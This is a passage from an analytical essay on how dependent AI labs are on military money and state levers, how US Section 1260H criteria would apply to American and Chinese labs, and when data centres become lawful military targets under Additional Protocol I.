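The Palantir and Lockheed figures and OpenAI's revenue come from the same essay. The shares aren't strictly comparable. Palantir's government customers include civilian bodies such as Britain's health service, and Lockheed's 92.5% presumably includes foreign governments, because the US government alone accounts for roughly three quarters of its sales. The two labs' percentages cover only the 2025 Pentagon agreements. They exclude civilian agencies, intelligence contracts and military money that reaches a lab through another company, as happened when Palantir and Amazon supplied Claude to the armed forces.

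The essay also puts the government's share of revenue at 5% for OpenAI and 2% for Anthropic, without explaining either figure. For OpenAI, 5% of 2025 revenue is $655 million, more than three times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. Either OpenAI had a lot of other government business or the estimate is too high. Even at 5%, OpenAI's dependence on government revenue would be much closer to an ordinary software company's than to Palantir's.

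### How much the Pentagon would have to spend

If a lab earns *P* from private customers and *M* from the military, the military share of its revenue is *M*/(*M* + *P*). With *P* at $67 billion a year, Anthropic would need about $78 billion a year from the Pentagon to reach Palantir's 53.7%. If Anthropic received the entire $13.4 billion request, its military share would be about 17%.

A young lab can become dependent on military money much more easily than an established one. For a company with $500 million a year from other customers, $100 million from the Pentagon would be 17% of its total revenue. Reflection, which had agreed to supply AI models for classified networks before releasing any, is more likely than OpenAI to become dependent in this way.

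*When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* argues that AI labs will come to depend on military money because military work gradually changes a company. Contracts last for years and tend to grow. Palantir's Maven contract, for example, started at $480 million and grew to nearly $1.3 billion. A lab that wants classified work also has to build a separate organisation with cleared staff and secure offices, which gives it a reason to seek more classified work. The essay adds that the labs were spending more than they earned in early 2026 and had no clear path to profit before 2027, so steady government income would be attractive.

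The last part of this argument no longer fits Anthropic, which had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its filing. The essay's history of Palantir also shows that dependence can fall. The government share of Palantir's revenue dropped from 58.2% in 2021 to 53.7% in 2025 because its commercial sales grew faster. The labs could still come to depend on military money, as Lockheed did over about 50 years, but their private revenue would first have to stop growing so fast.

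### The customers who might leave too

The Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's military contracts in March 2026, after designating the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic's revenue still grew 45% from the second quarter to the third. This is better evidence that the company could do without the Pentagon's own money than any figure for the military share of its revenue.

Private customers were a bigger worry. Anthropic's executives estimated in court filings of 9 March that the company could lose several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, Babu and Thomas of Reuters reported. The company's lawyer later gave a judge a wider range, from hundreds of millions to billions, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*. A loss of $2 billion would be 20 times the most that the Pentagon agreement could pay in a year, and about a seventh of Anthropic's annualised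 revenue in February, roughly $14 billion.

If even a small number of customers left, Anthropic would lose more than the agreement's value. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, estimated in June that business customers provided 80% of Anthropic's revenue and that more than 1,000 of them paid over $1 million a year. If 100 of those left, Anthropic would lose at least $100 million a year. Many large businesses also sell to the armed forces, or hope to, which gives them a reason to avoid a company the Pentagon has blacklisted.

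Anthropic had an incentive to give the court a high estimate, because it needed to show serious harm to get emergency relief. It had the opposite incentive with its customers. On 5 March, four days before the executives' filings, Amodei (2026) assured them that the designation left "the vast majority" of them unaffected. The two statements are compatible, since Amodei was describing the legal scope of one designation and the executives were estimating the damage from the whole campaign, including customers' fears. But they make the top of the range hard to rely on. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation and described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to a single company.

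Nobody has published a figure for how much Anthropic lost. In October, Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quoted the company's prospectus, which said only that the company "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) adds that Anthropic expects some customers might delay purchases, drop them or demand extra protection in their contracts, which would not show up as a lost sale.

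### Chips, power and permission to sell

A government can have a lot of power over a lab while buying little from it. The clearest example is the June 2026 export control letter that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. A letter that stopped all of Anthropic's sales for one day would now cost it more revenue than the Pentagon agreement could bring in over a year. Anthropic lost less in June than it would have in a complete shutdown, because its older models kept working. It has told investors that the government could do something similar again.

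Computing power is the next weak point. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand in October. The company expected to net about $117 billion more from its November listing and a concurrent private share sale, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Together, these sums cover less than a third of the commitments. The rest has to come from future customers, lenders and investors, who all watch whether the government is trying to ruin the company.

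Some suppliers also have military business. Cape Fear Advisors' investor newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports from SpaceX's prospectus that Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month ($15 billion a year), and that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. SpaceX launches military satellites, so an official could try to put pressure on Anthropic through it. SpaceX might cooperate readily because it owns xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. No public report shows that this has happened. Losing the contract would hurt Anthropic far more than losing a $100 million customer, unless it could find the same capacity elsewhere within the 90 days.

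AI labs depend on power and permits too, though these affect them more slowly. Cape Fear Advisors also describes a 20-year lease at a data centre campus in Kentucky, where about 401 megawatts of capacity should come online during 2027 and 2028. Delays to a grid connection or an environmental permit could hold up such a project for months, but state and local authorities, which the Pentagon can't direct, make many of those decisions.

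The labs also benefit when Washington restricts their competitors. Amodei has pushed for export controls on chips to keep Chinese labs behind (Buntz, 2026, *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*). A company that asks for these controls stands to lose if the government relaxes them. That loss is hard to estimate, and officials might be reluctant to help China just to punish one American company, so the controls probably give the government less leverage than an export letter does.

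Civilians control most of these levers. The levers don't count as military money, but they make a lab with a 0.2% military share more dependent on the state than that share indicates.

### Who could vote Anthropic into line

Investors' money doesn't bring much control over Anthropic either. The company set up its shares so that the people who own most of it can't run it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes five classes:

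| Class | Holder | Power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One vote per share, capped at 49.9% of the total together |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few limited matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders; one share | 50.1% of the vote on most matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | No votes, except where the law requires them |
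| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust; one share | Elects a majority of the board |

The trust has up to five trustees, none with a financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists national security among the subjects they should have expertise in. One trustee runs a national security think tank, and another belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on national security. Like the retired NSA director's seat on OpenAI's board, these ties suggest that the trustees might be sympathetic to people in government, but they don't show that anyone in government can give the trustees instructions. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

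A defence ministry that bought every Class A share on the stock exchange would therefore still be outvoted. Suppliers have already invested large sums and gained little influence. Google invested about $10 billion around the time of the listing, by Zinner's account, but the shares that Anthropic reserves for partners like Google have no ordinary vote. The structure also protects managers from shareholders who would rather end the dispute with the Pentagon. Those shareholders can sell their shares or sue, but they can't replace the founders.

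*Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) explains how concentrated control could make a company cheaper for the government to seize. The American constitution lets the government take private property if it pays fair compensation. If a company has one class of shares worth $200 million, taking 51% of them would cost about $102 million. At Anthropic, the government could try to take only the F and T shares, which control the company but carry no right to its profits. It might then owe far less than the $1.4 trillion at which Anthropic hoped to list. Ordinary shareholders could have a weak claim to compensation, because Anthropic had already warned them that the trust may act against their financial interests.

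Porcaro concedes that this would be legally novel, that shareholders would sue and that engineers might leave. A president might also need approval from Congress. The F share also disappears if the company that holds it has fewer than three founders for 90 days, so the founders might try to make it worthless by leaving. A court would have to decide whether that worked after a seizure. OpenAI has a similar weak point, since a nonprofit with 26% of its stock appoints the whole board.

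### A public stake

In June 2026 it looked possible that the US government would ask AI companies for shares. Buntz reports that President Trump told journalists on 5 June that his team would "look into" AI companies giving the public an ownership stake, and that senior officials had reportedly held preliminary talks with the companies. Days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in stock.

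Intel and U.S. Steel were recent precedents. In August 2025 the government took about 10% of Intel, a chipmaker, for $8.9 billion, most of which it had already awarded in grants. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. At U.S. Steel it got a "golden share", which gives the president a veto over certain decisions. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes government stakes in AI, notes that the administration used this power to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

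The size of a stake is therefore a poor guide to the power it brings. A single share in U.S. Steel gave the president more say over a factory than a 10% stake in Intel would have. If the government took a stake in a lab, it would matter whether it could veto releases, whether it had a board seat and which department held the shares. The Commerce Department handled the Intel deal, but in July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which mines rare earths. A similar Pentagon stake in a frontier lab, with a veto attached, would be much stronger evidence that the lab had become a military site than any of the contracts.

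Despite the talk in June, no public report shows that a lab has given the government shares, and none of the share classes in Anthropic's filing is for the state. The idea had opponents inside the administration, including Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, whom R Street quotes warning that nationalisation would speed up "the corporate-government fusion we’re already sliding toward". Distrust among foreign customers would be another obstacle. In a LinkedIn post that Buntz quotes, the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that nobody would trust an American AI company partly owned by the US government, and compared this to American distrust of the Chinese company Huawei. If Marcus is right, a public stake would reduce the lab's private revenue and so make it more dependent on the government than the shares alone would.

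### Can a rich lab say no?

The small share of AI labs' money that comes from the military suggests that private wealth keeps a lab independent. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argued in March that Anthropic's billions let it hire the best lawyers and fight for as long as necessary. It advised the company to win more customers without government contracts.

When Anthropic refused in February, it gave up an agreement worth less than 1% of its annualised revenue at the time, and it could afford two lawsuits. By contrast, the contractor that runs Los Alamos depends on the weapons budget, and it paused work when the nuclear weapons agency told it to.

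OpenAI and Google fit this pattern less well. OpenAI also had billions in private revenue, but it accepted "all lawful purposes" terms on the day Anthropic was cut off, though with safeguards of its own. Google is far richer than either. In 2018, after staff protests, it decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. By 2025 its parent company's revenue had nearly tripled, and Google had dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. In 2026 it agreed to supply models for classified networks. All three companies could afford to refuse, but whether they did also depended on what their managers wanted, and Google became more willing to work with the military as it got richer.

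Private revenue also failed to protect Anthropic when that revenue was at risk. The company fought the Pentagon, which could take away a small contract, but it obeyed the Commerce Department's letter in June, changed Fable 5 and promised officials earlier access to its models. Commercial success makes a lab less dependent on any one buyer, but it also gives the lab more to lose if someone can stop its sales. A military that wanted control over a rich lab would get further by persuading the Commerce Department to send such a letter than by offering a bigger contract.

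OpenAI and Anthropic each rate a 1 for dependence on military money from the Department of War. Anthropic kept training frontier models after the Department cancelled its contracts, and the known ceiling on OpenAI's 2025 agreement is small compared with its revenue. The cancellation is the best argument for rating Anthropic a 0, but the NSA's reported use of Mythos makes it unlikely that all of Anthropic's military income has stopped. The best argument for rating OpenAI a 2 is that the value of its 2026 classified work isn't publicly known. That work would need to be worth many times the 2025 agreement before losing it was likely to change what OpenAI builds.

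## The American list of Chinese military companies, applied to AI labs

US law has a test for whether a nominally civilian Chinese company serves China's military. Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021 requires the Pentagon to publish a yearly list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. Some of these companies are privately owned and have mostly civilian customers.

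### What makes a company military under Section 1260H

*WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia on a Chinese drug-research company, traces the list to 1998. That year, Congress wanted the names of companies that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, owned or controlled. Congress widened the definition in 2004, 2021 and 2024.

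Under the current version, a company must operate in the United States, at least indirectly, and must provide commercial services, manufacture, produce or export. It must also meet one of these clauses:

| Clause | Who meets it |
|---|---|
| Ownership or control | A company that one of the named Chinese bodies owns or controls, even indirectly |
| Agency | A company that acts for one of those bodies, officially or not |
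| Affiliation | A company "in close formal or informal association" with one of them |
| Contribution | A "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry |

The named bodies include the PLA, the Ministry of State Security (China's main civilian intelligence agency) and the police. They also include the industry ministry (MIIT), the body that manages the central government's state-owned companies (SASAC) and the agency that coordinates defence research (SASTIND). MIIT regulates telecoms and software, so few large Chinese technology companies could show that they have no close association with it.

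Affiliation used to be harder to prove. In March 2021, a judge blocked the Pentagon from listing the phone maker Xiaomi under the older law, reading "affiliated" to mean effective control or common ownership. The Pentagon's evidence was Xiaomi's investment in 5G and AI and a state award to its founder. Congress added affiliation to Section 1260H in December 2024, and the law now defines it much more loosely than the judge did.

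Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. The contributor clause covers, among others, a company that:

- knowingly receives government help through science and technology programmes that military planners started;
- is affiliated with MIIT, for example through a research partnership;
- takes help or policy guidance from SASTIND;
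- has its premises in a military-civil fusion zone;
- holds a licence for military production;
- has won the government's "Single Champion" title.

The 2021 text also let the secretary of defence add any other company he considered appropriate. These clauses apply whether or not a military officer can give the company orders.

Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been barred from signing contracts with listed companies, and from 2027 it cannot buy their products through anyone else. The departments of Homeland Security and Energy have their own restrictions. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warns that listing also makes a company more likely to be put on a separate list that restricts American investors. Listing is not a sanction, and a listed company can still sell to American consumers, but private customers do react to it. WuXi's customers began cancelling contracts within weeks.

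### Alibaba and Baidu

On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and Baidu, which makes the Ernie models, to its list of Chinese military companies. The update added 65 entities and removed 10, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). Tang's *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (2026) puts the new total at 188. Tencent, which also trains large models, was already on the January 2025 version.

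The Pentagon has to publish a justification for each company, but it can be very short. WuXi's was one sentence, and the company saw excerpts of the underlying report only after suing. The most detailed public allegations against Alibaba come from a White House memorandum that the Financial Times described in November 2025. The memorandum accused Alibaba of supporting Chinese military operations against American targets and of giving the PLA access to customer data. The newspaper could not verify the allegations, and Alibaba denied them.

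Alibaba and Baidu both reject the listing. Alibaba told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that it is neither a military company nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy (*Alibaba, Baidu reject 'baseless' Pentagon list of military-related firms*, 2026). Baidu saw "no credible justification" for its inclusion. Associated Press' *Pentagon Adds Alibaba, BYD and Baidu to Chinese Military Companies List* (2026) reported that China's embassy accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security".

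Alibaba sued in June and won an injunction on 26 October, but it is still on the list, and the ruling did not settle whether it belongs there. *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) explains that the ruling concerns only lobbying. Under the blocked rule, a Pentagon contractor could lose its contracts for using a lobbyist who also worked for Alibaba. Alibaba had fired dozens of its Washington lobbyists after the listing.

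### How little evidence a listing takes

*SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* is the best guide to what judges require. In it, Garcia (2026) wrote for the D.C. Circuit that the evidence threshold "is not high". The Pentagon had concluded that DJI, the world's largest drone maker, knowingly received help from China's military planners. Its public evidence was that a planning agency had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", and that a news article said such centres receive subsidies and tax breaks. DJI objected that the article did not show it had received any of these benefits, but the court accepted the Pentagon's inference.

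DJI also argued that Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell had the same status and made products with military uses, but were not on the list. The court replied that the secretary does not have to investigate every similar company before listing one.

The government lost on one point, whether DJI contributes to China's defence industry. Officials had redacted their whole explanation, leaving only the heading, and the lower court had supplied its own reasoning. The D.C. Circuit sent the question back for a judge to examine the classified version, so DJI may stay on the list for reasons it is not allowed to read.

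Some military ties are too weak to support a listing. The Pentagon's case for listing WuXi relied on a 5.32% stake held through a state-owned aircraft maker's fund, studies with universities that SASTIND supervises, and one study with a PLA hospital. On 7 August the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found the listing probably arbitrary and suspended it.

Eleven days later, the D.C. Circuit held in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026) that the Pentagon must show a company the unclassified evidence against it and let it respond before listing it. The court didn't decide whether the evidence against Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, was good enough. Alibaba also complains of an unfair process, so it could win without a judge testing the evidence against it, but its case is in California, where D.C. Circuit rulings aren't binding.

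A listing therefore shows that the Pentagon had some evidence of a link, though the link may be weak. A company's absence shows even less, because politics affects the timing of updates. The Pentagon released an updated list on 13 February 2026, withdrew it about an hour later, and published a new version in June with the same sentence about WuXi.

### What the United States alleges about DeepSeek

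Alibaba and Baidu are conglomerates that also train models. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, are more like OpenAI and Anthropic because training models is their main business. Reports on the June additions do not mention DeepSeek or Moonshot. The "operating in the United States" condition may be harder to meet for labs whose models Americans can download and run without dealing with the lab.

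DeepSeek has come close to being added to a different blacklist, the Entity List, which restricts exports to a company. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a panel of US agencies had approved the listing, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The alleged ground was that DeepSeek contributes to China's military and intelligence services, according to Collins (2026) in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*. In October the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek from civilian agencies' computer systems, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's announcement, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). That ban is poor evidence of military ties, since a government could reasonably keep any rival country's software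 off its computers.

An unnamed US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence services and that its name appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the PLA and its suppliers. Reuters could not verify the records. Even if the count is right, it may show very little about the company, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and a PLA contractor can install them without telling anyone. Chinese military researchers did the same with Meta's published model Llama, and nobody concluded that Meta worked for the PLA. An invoice for custom work by DeepSeek's engineers would be much better evidence.

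The Cairo Review essay, by contrast, finds no evidence of deep military involvement. Both sides could be right if "support" means occasional technical help. The essay does not draw on the intelligence that American officials may have, and they have published almost none of it.

### Steering without ownership

The essay argues this is because Beijing can influence private labs in so many ways that it seldom needs to take them over, and because a takeover might drive away the researchers who make them useful. It calls this "state steering".

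Computing power is one of the state's strongest tools for influencing labs. SASAC is pushing state-owned companies to build more of it, and the government's five-year plan covers the purchase and leasing of computing services. A lab short of chips has good reason to please whoever allocates them. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, and that technical problems with the Huawei chips delayed its next model. If the report is right, the state changed what a private lab did without buying a share in it.

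Procurement works similarly, because state-owned companies are among the largest potential customers for AI and can favour labs that follow official priorities. Both tools also create links that Section 1260H penalises. A lab that rents computers from a state-owned company under a SASAC programme might already count as indirectly affiliated with SASAC.

Chinese officials also limit travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that they had told leading AI researchers and founders to avoid the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had given up their passports. These limits make it harder for staff to leave for a foreign competitor, which weakens the check that jhallard considers most important in California.

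Communist Party branches are a less visible channel. The Party expects a branch in any company with at least three Party members, and Chinese law requires companies to support the branch's activities. A branch in a private company can pass on official wishes and report back, but it normally has no formal power to overrule managers. Outsiders rarely learn how much influence a branch has in a particular lab.

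DeepSeek's levels on the six criteria look like this:

| Criterion | Level | Reason | Strongest ground for a different level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody of model weights | 1 | The lab publishes its weights, so the PLA can have a copy | 0, because no agency is known to have received one before the public |
| Classified work | 0 | No contract is public | 1, if the US official was right that it serves military researchers |
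| Chain of command | 2 | Officials reportedly influenced its choice of chips and its staff's travel | 3, because Chinese law obliges companies to assist intelligence work |
| Control over release | 2 | Chatbots for the Chinese public need official registration | 3, because a service in China cannot launch without it |
| Limits on publication | 0 | The lab publishes detailed research papers | 2, if travel limits also restrict what staff tell foreigners |
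| Dependence on military money | 0 | Its parent, a hedge fund, paid for its rise | 1, if the PLA or its suppliers pay for technical help |

The Cyberspace Administration, a civilian body, registers chatbots, and no report shows that the PLA ordered any of the other measures. But the distinction between civilian and military bodies matters less in China than in the United States, because both kinds answer to the Party.

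Moonshot probably belongs at similar levels, but there is less evidence, especially for chain of command, where a 1 would be just as defensible. It also has a listed investor, Alibaba, which disclosed in 2024 that it had bought about 36% of Moonshot, though later funding rounds have probably reduced that share.

DeepSeek seems easier for its government to steer than OpenAI or Anthropic, but less involved in military work.

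### The same clauses with the country changed

If China passed an equivalent law about "American military companies", it would name the US armed forces in place of the PLA and the CIA in place of the Ministry of State Security. The rough counterparts to MIIT and SASTIND are the Commerce Department and the Pentagon's research office, respectively, but SASAC has no real American equivalent.

| Clause | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
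|---|---|---|---|
| Operates in the other country | Doubtful; it does not offer ChatGPT in China | Doubtful; it does not offer Claude there | Yes; it sells advertising to Chinese exporters |
| Ownership or control | No | No | No |
| Agency | Arguable, for engineers working inside the military | Arguable, if its engineers work inside the NSA | No public evidence |
| Affiliation with the military | Yes, through its classified agreement | Yes, through the NSA, despite the Pentagon's ban | Yes, through its classified agreement |
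| Help from a military technology programme | Probably, through its 2025 Pentagon agreement | Probably, until the Pentagon cancelled its agreement | Probably, through its 2025 Pentagon agreement |
| Research tie to the industry ministry | Yes, through model testing with Commerce | Yes, through model testing with Commerce | Probably, through model testing with Commerce |
| Licence for military work | Probably; it has cleared engineers | Yes, if a Top Secret facility clearance counts | Probably; it supplies classified networks |

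The row on help from a military technology programme is the most debatable, because payment for work is different from a subsidy. But the court accepted one news article as evidence of DJI's tax breaks, so it would probably need little more than a signed Pentagon agreement here.

Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) cites press reports that Google's classified contract permits "any lawful government purpose" and gives the company no veto over lawful operations. It also mentions a report that American forces used Claude, through Palantir, in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. That is far stronger evidence of military links than WuXi's hospital study.

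Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would all easily meet the affiliation clause. Google would belong on the list, and the other two would too if Chinese officials interpreted "indirectly" operating in China as loosely as the law allows.

This doesn't make any of them a military site. A level 1 relationship with the government is enough to meet the affiliation clause, which would also cover Microsoft, Amazon and many American research universities. Congress wrote the law broadly to keep risky suppliers out of the Pentagon's purchases. For that purpose, wrongly listing a company does the Pentagon little harm, although it can seriously harm the company.

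The comparison shows that anyone who treats Alibaba's listing as sufficient proof that it is a military company cannot also call OpenAI civilian. Distinguishing the two requires other evidence, and the best candidate is whether a company can refuse its own military's demands. Anthropic refused a demand from the Pentagon and sued it. Alibaba has also sued the Pentagon, but it is hard to imagine Alibaba suing the PLA in a Chinese court. The criteria in Section 1260H leave out this important difference.

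### How each country reads the other's labs

The Fudan analysis is more careful than American descriptions of Chinese opinion might suggest. It relies heavily on Pentagon statements and Western news reports. It argues that using several suppliers weakens each company's power to enforce its own rules, and that restrictions without a veto can become soft principles. It finds the public evidence insufficient to blame AI for the strike on the school in Minab, Iran, and recommends better records and independent audits.

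According to The Cairo Review, other Chinese analysts go further and see the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, and the presence of the company's engineers at the NSA, as proof that Washington will not let a lab's values override national security. American lab leaders strengthen this belief when they compare AI to nuclear weapons, because analysts who assume that the labs and the state work together take such remarks as government policy. The essay predicts that Beijing will also see the withdrawal of Fable 5 more as a sign that the labs are part of a national security system than as a safety dispute.

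These analysts are right that the government punished Anthropic for refusing, but the company kept its two prohibitions. Many American analysts make a similar mistake about China when they treat state steering of labs as proof that the labs are already nationalised.

Such misreadings could become true. The essay lists what might lead each government to take harder control of its labs. One trigger for Beijing is evidence that American labs have crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private companies with other priorities. One for Washington is evidence that a rival has combined frontier models with its armed forces. Suppose the Pentagon puts more models on classified networks, and Chinese planners respond by demanding DeepSeek's next model for the PLA before its release. Each government could honestly call its own step defensive, but American officials would then have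 a much better case for blacklisting DeepSeek and a stronger argument for earlier access to American models.

So far the visible reactions have been milder. Beijing announced sanctions on ten American military-related companies two weeks after the June list, as Tang reported, and Washington held back from blacklisting DeepSeek. It would be more worrying if several Chinese labs stopped publishing the weights of their best models at about the same time. They might do it to make money, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, but foreign analysts would still lose their easiest way to check what those models can do.

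## Data centres and laboratories as targets in war

A Chinese company loses contracts if the Pentagon calls it military, but in a war an enemy may bomb the facilities of a company it regards as military. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The Intercept (2026) described the strikes as the first deliberate attack on private data centres in military history.

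The law of war has its own test for when a civilian building becomes a lawful target. The test depends little on who owns the building or who gives its managers orders, so its result can differ from that of the six criteria.

### The military-objective test

The test comes from Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. A building is a military objective only if it meets two conditions:

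- By its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to military action.
- Destroying, capturing or disabling it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

A building that is not a military objective is civilian, and attacking it on purpose is illegal. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that calling a building "critical" or "essential" makes no legal difference. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined Additional Protocol I, but its definition of a military objective binds them as customary law, and the Pentagon's law of war manual uses it.

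The conditions that matter for data centres are use (what the computers are doing now) and purpose (what someone intends them to do later). Under the prevailing view, an attacker in doubt must presume the building is civilian. An attacker may not strike even a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The attacker must also take feasible precautions, such as hacking a server instead of bombing it if that would disable it just as well.

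The American government interprets "effective contribution" more broadly than most. Its manual includes objects that help an enemy sustain a war, which can cover exports that pay for the fighting. American aircraft bombed the Islamic State's oil trucks in 2015 on roughly this theory. Most other governments and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) want a closer connection to combat. An enemy could use the American view to justify attacking American AI companies' data centres, arguing that they support the economy that funds the war. That argument would be fairly weak, because the American government doesn't depend on one industry for its income as the Islamic State did on oil.

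### What Iran hit in the Gulf

On 2 March, Amazon confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two of its facilities in the UAE and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third, in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). Further failures in April took Amazon's Bahrain operation completely offline. Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that Amazon announced on 15 September that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. Most customers had moved elsewhere by then.

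The evidence for other strikes is weaker. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reports that Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack but didn't name the company. On 2 April Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai, but IntelliNews reported that nobody could independently verify the claim. In July the Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's Bahrain centre with cruise missiles. Amazon and officials in Bahrain and the United States had not responded when Euronews (2026) reported the claim.

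Like Iran, the United States and Israel have been accused of attacking data centres. Their forces reportedly bombed at least two in Tehran on 5 March, according to *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026). SMEX, a digital rights group, says one of them was reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guards.

Amazon's Gulf sites ran services for businesses, banks and government bodies, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). No public evidence shows that any armed force used them. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, by the legal scholars Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, the Pentagon's cloud contractors must normally keep its data inside the United States or on Pentagon premises, which is a reason to doubt that it stored data at the Gulf sites. It is more plausible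 that a military ran AI models there, because computers close to the fighting respond faster.

Iranian state television said the March strikes were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in helping enemy armed forces and spies. Taken literally, this comes close to admitting that Iran had not established the centres' role before bombing them, as an attacker must. The wording may be a translation problem, since The Intercept understood the statement to mean that Iran wanted to highlight the role. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports a more specific justification, that the American military used the sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations.

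Iran's case for the July strike was even weaker. NDTV reported that the Guards called the Bahrain site an "intelligence data centre". But Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* says they also presented the attack as a response to the American bombing of an unfinished nuclear plant, and the Protocol forbids reprisals against civilian property. Amazon's Bahrain operation had already been offline for three months, so destroying it could hardly have offered a definite military advantage unless someone was about to restore it for military use.

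Moffet and Travers conclude that the March strikes were probably war crimes. Klonowska and Schmitt agree that the strikes were illegal if no military was using the sites or was almost certain to use them, but think the public facts don't allow a final judgment.

The sites also had civilian customers, so military use alone would not have settled whether the strikes were lawful. The United States and Israel hold that a shared building becomes a military objective as a whole, and that an attacker need not count damage to its civilian parts when weighing proportionality. The ICRC says the attacker must count that damage. Moffet and Travers go further and argue that bombing a shared data centre may be indiscriminate, since a bomb can't be confined to the military servers. Iran would therefore have an easier defence under the American reading of the law than under the ICRC's. It would still have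 to show good grounds for believing that a military was using the sites, and RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* calls it highly unlikely that Iran knew.

Lawyers also disagree about whether data is property. If it isn't, an attacker judging proportionality doesn't have to count the permanent loss of customers' records unless it leads to physical harm, for example by leaving a hospital unable to treat its patients.

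### Claude inside Maven

American forces reportedly used Claude to speed up their strikes on Iran. It ran inside Palantir's Maven software, which RUSI says Amazon hosts. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. If that is right, the computers running Maven and Claude easily met the "use" condition.

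Palantir is one of two companies that have distanced themselves from the worst strike of the war, which killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. It says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That may be true, since press reports described by Newsweek blame outdated intelligence and ignored warnings as well as over-reliance on AI. But Article 52 concerns contribution to military action, and targeting software that works perfectly contributes at least as much as software that fails.

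Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web. This is believable, because Anthropic can't see the Department of War's prompts. But his not knowing would not protect a data centre, since a building can contribute to an attack without its owner or the model's developer knowing. Anthropic's contractual ban on fully autonomous weapons would not protect it either, because a model that only suggests targets to an officer still contributes to the attack.

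None of this made Anthropic's own buildings lawful targets. Klonowska and Schmitt stress that a military contract isn't enough, because the particular building under attack has to serve the military. A lab's offices can therefore remain civilian even while its model is in daily use in a war.

### Three buildings, three answers

| Place | Contribution to military action | Advantage from destroying it | Likely status in a war |
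|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre running a model for targeting | Yes, through its current use | Usually definite, but smaller if the work can move | Military objective |
| Data centre training the next general model | Arguable, if the armed forces have firm plans to use it | Uncertain and months away | Civilian in most cases |
| Office of AI researchers | Seldom close enough to the fighting | Usually speculative | Civilian in most cases |

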